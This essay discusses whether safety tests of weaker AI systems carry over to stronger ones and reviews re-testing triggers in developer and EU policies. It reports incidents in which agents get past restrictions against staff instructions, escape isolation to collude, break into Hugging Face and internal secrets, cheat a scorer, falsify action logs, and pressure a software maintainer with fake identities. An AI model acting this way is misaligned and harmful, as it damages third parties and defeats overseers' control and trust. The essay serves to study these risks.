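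All three views change if AI systems do much of the research themselves. Automated researchers would try more combinations, but testing a thousand times faster would only let them cover sets with roughly one more part. If the workshop with 1,000 parts ran a billion tests a year instead of a million, it could test every set of three in two months, but every set of four would still take about 41 years and every set of five about 8,250.

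Searching for improvements is easier in AI research than in the workshop because most experiments give a score. A slightly better training method usually produces a slightly better result, so an automated researcher can build on partial successes. This favours recombination and range extension. It may help less with untried dimensions, because a system that keeps whatever raises the score on existing tests is unlikely to pursue an idea that lowers it at first. The small models whose scores stayed near zero on new strategies are consistent with this, but they aren't good evidence about the systems that would do the research.

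How fast research could accelerate depends on the strength of the feedback. Suppose each improvement from automated research makes possible another *r* times as large in the next round. As in a nuclear chain reaction, the improvements die out if *r* is below 1. When *r* is 0.9, for example, they add up to ten times the first one. If *r* stays above 1, the improvements keep growing until something runs out, such as computing power or easy-to-find ideas.

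Christiano doesn't accept that AI has a critical point of this kind. He argues that if a model slightly cleverer than you would reach superintelligence in 20 years, you could make yourself slightly cleverer and get there in about 20 years too. He thinks diminishing returns work roughly the same way whether the AI or its engineers come up with the improvements. In that case, weaker systems are just slower, and they give some warning of what stronger ones will do. His argument assumes that the weaker system can make itself slightly cleverer, which someone who believes in a missing ingredient would deny.

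Byrnes gets a fast rise without any feedback. He uses a formula from Bostrom, in which

rate of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving.

People who expect language models to speed up their own development think the effort will grow faster than the difficulty. Byrnes thinks the difficulty will be very low once somebody has the right algorithm, so an ordinary amount of effort will be enough.

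He also doubts that language models will find it. He expects them to help as search engines and programming tools do, and says he isn't sure it matters, because the dangerous period comes afterwards. That follows if the last stretch takes 30 person-years or less, since a small team could finish it quickly without help. But if it takes 3,000 person-years, a hundred people would need 30 years, while 100,000 automated researchers of the same ability would need about 11 days, assuming they could divide the work perfectly and never had to wait for an experiment.

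## What tests of familiar AI systems show about new ones

If AI research speeds up, developers will have less time to test each system before the next one arrives, so they will have to rely more on what they learned from older ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that this can't work for the systems that matter most.

Engineers normally make things safe by trying a method, watching it fail and fixing it. AI developers can do this while their systems are too weak to overpower them. But if they build a system that could overpower them, and their method for controlling it fails, nobody will be able to fix the method afterwards. The method therefore has to work the first time, under conditions where nobody has tested it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

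This applies claim (b), that past safety is weak evidence outside explored territory. It doesn't depend on a capability jump, because even if AI improves very smoothly, some system has to be the first that could win. But it needs a reason why a method that worked on slightly weaker systems might fail on that one. One possible reason is that behaviour depends on opportunity. If a clerk has never had the keys to the safe, even a perfect record is weak evidence of what the clerk would do with them.

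### Can weaker systems stand in for stronger ones?

The most common reply is that weaker systems will fail first, while people can still learn from the failures. Suppose developers build ten more generations of AI, and only the tenth could overpower them. If a control method is equally likely to stop working at any of the ten, there is a 90 per cent chance that it fails early enough to fix. But if half of the possible failures depend on opportunity, like the clerk's, those would all appear in the tenth generation, and the chance of an early failure would drop to 45 per cent. These numbers are invented, but much of the disagreement is about what share of failures depend on opportunity.

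A related reply is that the change will be gradual. The tenth generation would be only a little more capable than the ninth, and developers could give each one a little more freedom, as the bank might start by trusting the clerk with the petty cash. OpenAI defends a version of this in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), arguing that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should also use new models in a limited, monitored way and be ready to pause them. The plan seems sensible for today's systems. For a system that could overpower its developers, it assumes that they could still pause it, which Yudkowsky and Soares doubt.

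Developers can also simulate some of the dangerous conditions. They might give a model control of a fake company network and see whether it tries to keep that control. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar test in which teams of OpenAI's strongest models try to get out of their training environment, reach the internet or contact agents in other environments. This tests the barriers well, but it shows little about whether a model would attack them without being asked. A model that recognises a staged test may also behave better than it would otherwise.

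Three incidents in the summer of 2026 help us judge these replies. None involved a system that could overpower its makers, so they can't settle the argument, but they show how well developers' tests carried over to smaller changes.

### A model that kept trying

OpenAI built a model to work on its own for very long periods. The company's existing tests, designed for models that ran for shorter periods, missed some of the behaviour that staff saw when they began using the new model internally. In one evaluation, staff told the model to post its results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but it followed the task's public instructions, which asked people to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour getting past restrictions that should have stopped it from posting there, whereas earlier models had given up.

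Longer runs matter because they allow more attempts. If each attempt to get past an obstacle has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 1 per cent for 10 attempts, 10 per cent for 100 and 63 per cent for 1,000. A restriction that looks secure in a short test may therefore be very insecure in a long one, even if the model's chance of success per attempt is no higher.

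The change was mostly a range extension, with models running for longer, and people could have foreseen this part of the problem. But longer runs did more than allow more attempts. OpenAI found that its models became worse at retaining their instructions. It also found sequences of actions in which each step looked acceptable but nobody would have approved the result. Safeguards that checked one action at a time could miss these sequences.

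OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions. When it then replayed some of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. This is a fairly good example of the first reply, since the system failed while people could still notice and respond.

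On 20 July, OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since restoring access. The same day, it discovered that its agents had attacked another company during evaluations that ran without its monitors.

### Agents that should have been alone

The other company was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI's agents had been taking a test called ExploitGym, in which they have to exploit a software flaw. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the attack for METR and another research group, Redwood Research, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

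OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and intended to keep them isolated from each other, but about 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They also broke into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets.

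The attack grew out of attempts to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks agents discussed with each other. The agents had already found a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. But their written reasoning shows that they expected the automatic scorer to reject such answers, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. That expectation was wrong, so the attack did not improve their results.

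The model behind most of the activity wasn't unusually large. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI describing it as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model involved, but trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. Its persistence was a stronger form of a familiar trait. The collaboration looks more like a recombination, because OpenAI already had agents that worked in teams and agents that worked separately on hard tests. It hadn't planned for agents from separate tests to form a team.

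The result was an interaction in the strict sense. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Among 1,200 agents, there are 719,400 pairs (1,200 × 1,199 / 2) that might exchange information, and a test of one agent alone covers none of them. OpenAI had disabled communication between many of these agents, but it only assumed that this setting would hold, much as the Ariane engineers assumed that a number in their software would stay within its limit.

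There were many warning signs. In May, agents started leaving messages for each other during training. Later that month, an OpenAI team noticed the messages and saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the evaluation. The security team later closed the routes it knew about, and testing resumed. OpenAI now accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of these signs. It also estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

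So there were weaker traces of the hazard, as the coverage argument requires, and people could read them in plain English, but nobody connected them in time. This partly supports the view that intermediate systems are informative, but it also shows that someone has to be responsible for acting on the information.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, was also surprised. Her *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) lists five things she had got wrong beforehand, including the number of agents and how much they communicated. In the publicly known cases from six months earlier, single agents had typically edited tests or looked up answers. Compared with those cases, she feels the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. That fraction is hard to interpret because nobody can measure the whole distance. Her observation that scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness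 all increased within six months is more useful. Gradual progress in each of these respects may still produce a large change when it happens in all of them together.

Cotra also worries that the next warning will be less clear. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. The falsifications were small experiments, easy to spot and meant to fool the scorer rather than people. But people can learn from intermediate systems only if they can find out what those systems did.

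After the attack, OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym, and found that the rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's software and instructions. A model's good behaviour in ChatGPT is therefore weak evidence of how it will behave in a bare test environment.

### Internet access that used to be acceptable

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident a few days later. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge with seven models. The testers had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project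 and created fake identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

If the five other models had misbehaved as often as Mythos 5, the chance of getting 44 clean runs would have been about 3 in 100,000. The choice of model therefore seems to have mattered a lot. But this figure overstates the certainty, because the runs weren't independent. Later agents found and reused accounts and files that an earlier one had left online.

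AISI had allowed internet access in such tests for years, and had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models. It admits that it didn't revisit this judgement quickly enough as models improved. We can call the change a recombination (a new model in an old arrangement) or an extension of the range of capability. Either way, the earlier tests had shown that certain models were safe enough with internet access, and AISI had in effect assumed that this would hold whatever the model.

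The general danger was foreseeable by then. Hugging Face had disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI had admitted its part on 21 July, four days before the first of the actions AISI recorded. That was enough time to pause a test, though not long to redesign one. The particular behaviour was harder to predict. AISI had never seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way, and hadn't told the agents not to.

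AISI can't yet say when the agents understood that their actions were real, or how far they treated the situation as fictional. If models often can't tell a simulation from reality, simulated tests are more informative than critics fear, but a model may also do real harm while treating the situation as an exercise.

Both incidents also involved tasks that were impossible or that agents took to be impossible. Developers can recreate such tasks in a sealed environment, and OpenAI now trains its models to stop or ask for help when a task seems broken. This is probably the best support in these cases for the third reply, since testers can simulate an impossible task much more easily than a chance to overpower humanity.

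Testing a barrier doesn't guarantee that it will hold. OpenAI hardened its research environments over the summer and had people attack them to find weaknesses. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a model in training still got limited internet access on 20 September, and OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

### When does a changed system need new tests?

Nobody can repeat every test after every change, so developers and regulators use triggers, which are rules about when a change is large enough to need a new assessment or stronger safeguards.

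OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bases its main triggers on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches the "High" level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the "Critical" level, the framework also requires safeguards during development. OpenAI decided on 7 August that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, ran more evaluations, and confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*.

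A capability trigger can miss a change in behaviour. A model might become much more persistent, or more willing to work with other agents, without scoring higher on a test of what it can do alone. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, points out that cybersecurity was the only category that triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developers' intentions.

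OpenAI has since added rules that depend on how people use a model. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) requires automated monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. For Astra, the rule covers all use with tools. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing the monitored work needs. With monitoring, nobody has to predict which change will matter, as long as the monitor can detect bad behaviour when it happens. OpenAI also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public use.

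Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy called for a full assessment when a model had at least four times the "effective compute" of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of improvements had accumulated from further training and better ways of drawing out a model's abilities. Effective compute is a measure that combines computing power with better methods. Anthropic then replaced this policy with one built around regular risk reports. These can cover any kind of change, including new tools, but some changes will happen between reports.

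The European Union's rule on modified models is mainly about who is responsible. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10²⁵ calculations to train, the modification would have to use more than 10²⁵. For the most powerful models, a provider's duties include evaluation. New tools, longer runs, extra copies and better harnesses count as zero toward the threshold because they involve no training, even if a harness raises a score as much as Astra's did on the ARC puzzles.

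In November 2026, OpenAI proposed a further trigger for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* suggests that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards each time their models pass a new capability threshold, based partly on *perplexity*. This measures how well a model predicts text:

perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + ... + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*),

where each *p* is the probability that the model gave to the next piece of text before seeing it. A model that always gave the right answer a 1 in 4 chance would have a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower values.

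Perplexity is useful for tracking the effects of scale and training, but a thousand copies of a model have the same perplexity as one. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. OpenAI proposes using other evaluations alongside perplexity.

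| Trigger | Changes it detects well | Changes it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's High and Critical levels | Greater ability in a listed area of danger | Persistence, and abilities that appear only when many copies work together |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule for tool use | Misbehaviour by a capable model with tools | Misbehaviour by weaker models, or that the monitor doesn't recognise |
| OpenAI's review at each stage | Wider access and new users | More copies or longer runs within one stage |
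| Anthropic's former compute and six-month rules | Larger models and accumulated improvements | New tools or many copies soon after an assessment |
| The EU's one-third rule | Extensive retraining by another company | Light retraining, new tools, longer runs and many copies |
| OpenAI's proposed perplexity thresholds | Better prediction from scale and training | New tools, step-by-step reasoning and many copies |

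Incidents can also act as triggers. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to find out, among other things, whether the misbehaviour emerged suddenly and whether the planned fixes would address its causes. Knowing whether it emerged suddenly would help show whether a more gradual approach could have given useful warning.

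Another approach comes from drug regulation, where a manufacturer normally needs a new approval to leave its approved design space. AI developers could list the running times, numbers of copies, tools and kinds of access that they have tested, and run new tests before going beyond them. Three levels of each would give 81 configurations, but nine well-chosen ones would cover every pair of levels. If bad behaviour appears in 1 run in 35, as it did for GPT-5.6 Sol at AISI, testers need about 100 runs per configuration for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it at least once in that configuration. Nine configurations would take about 900 runs, and developers would have to repeat them for each new model.

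Such a list would also have to include conditions that developers intend to prevent. In July, OpenAI would have listed communication between the ExploitGym agents as "none" and tested only that level.
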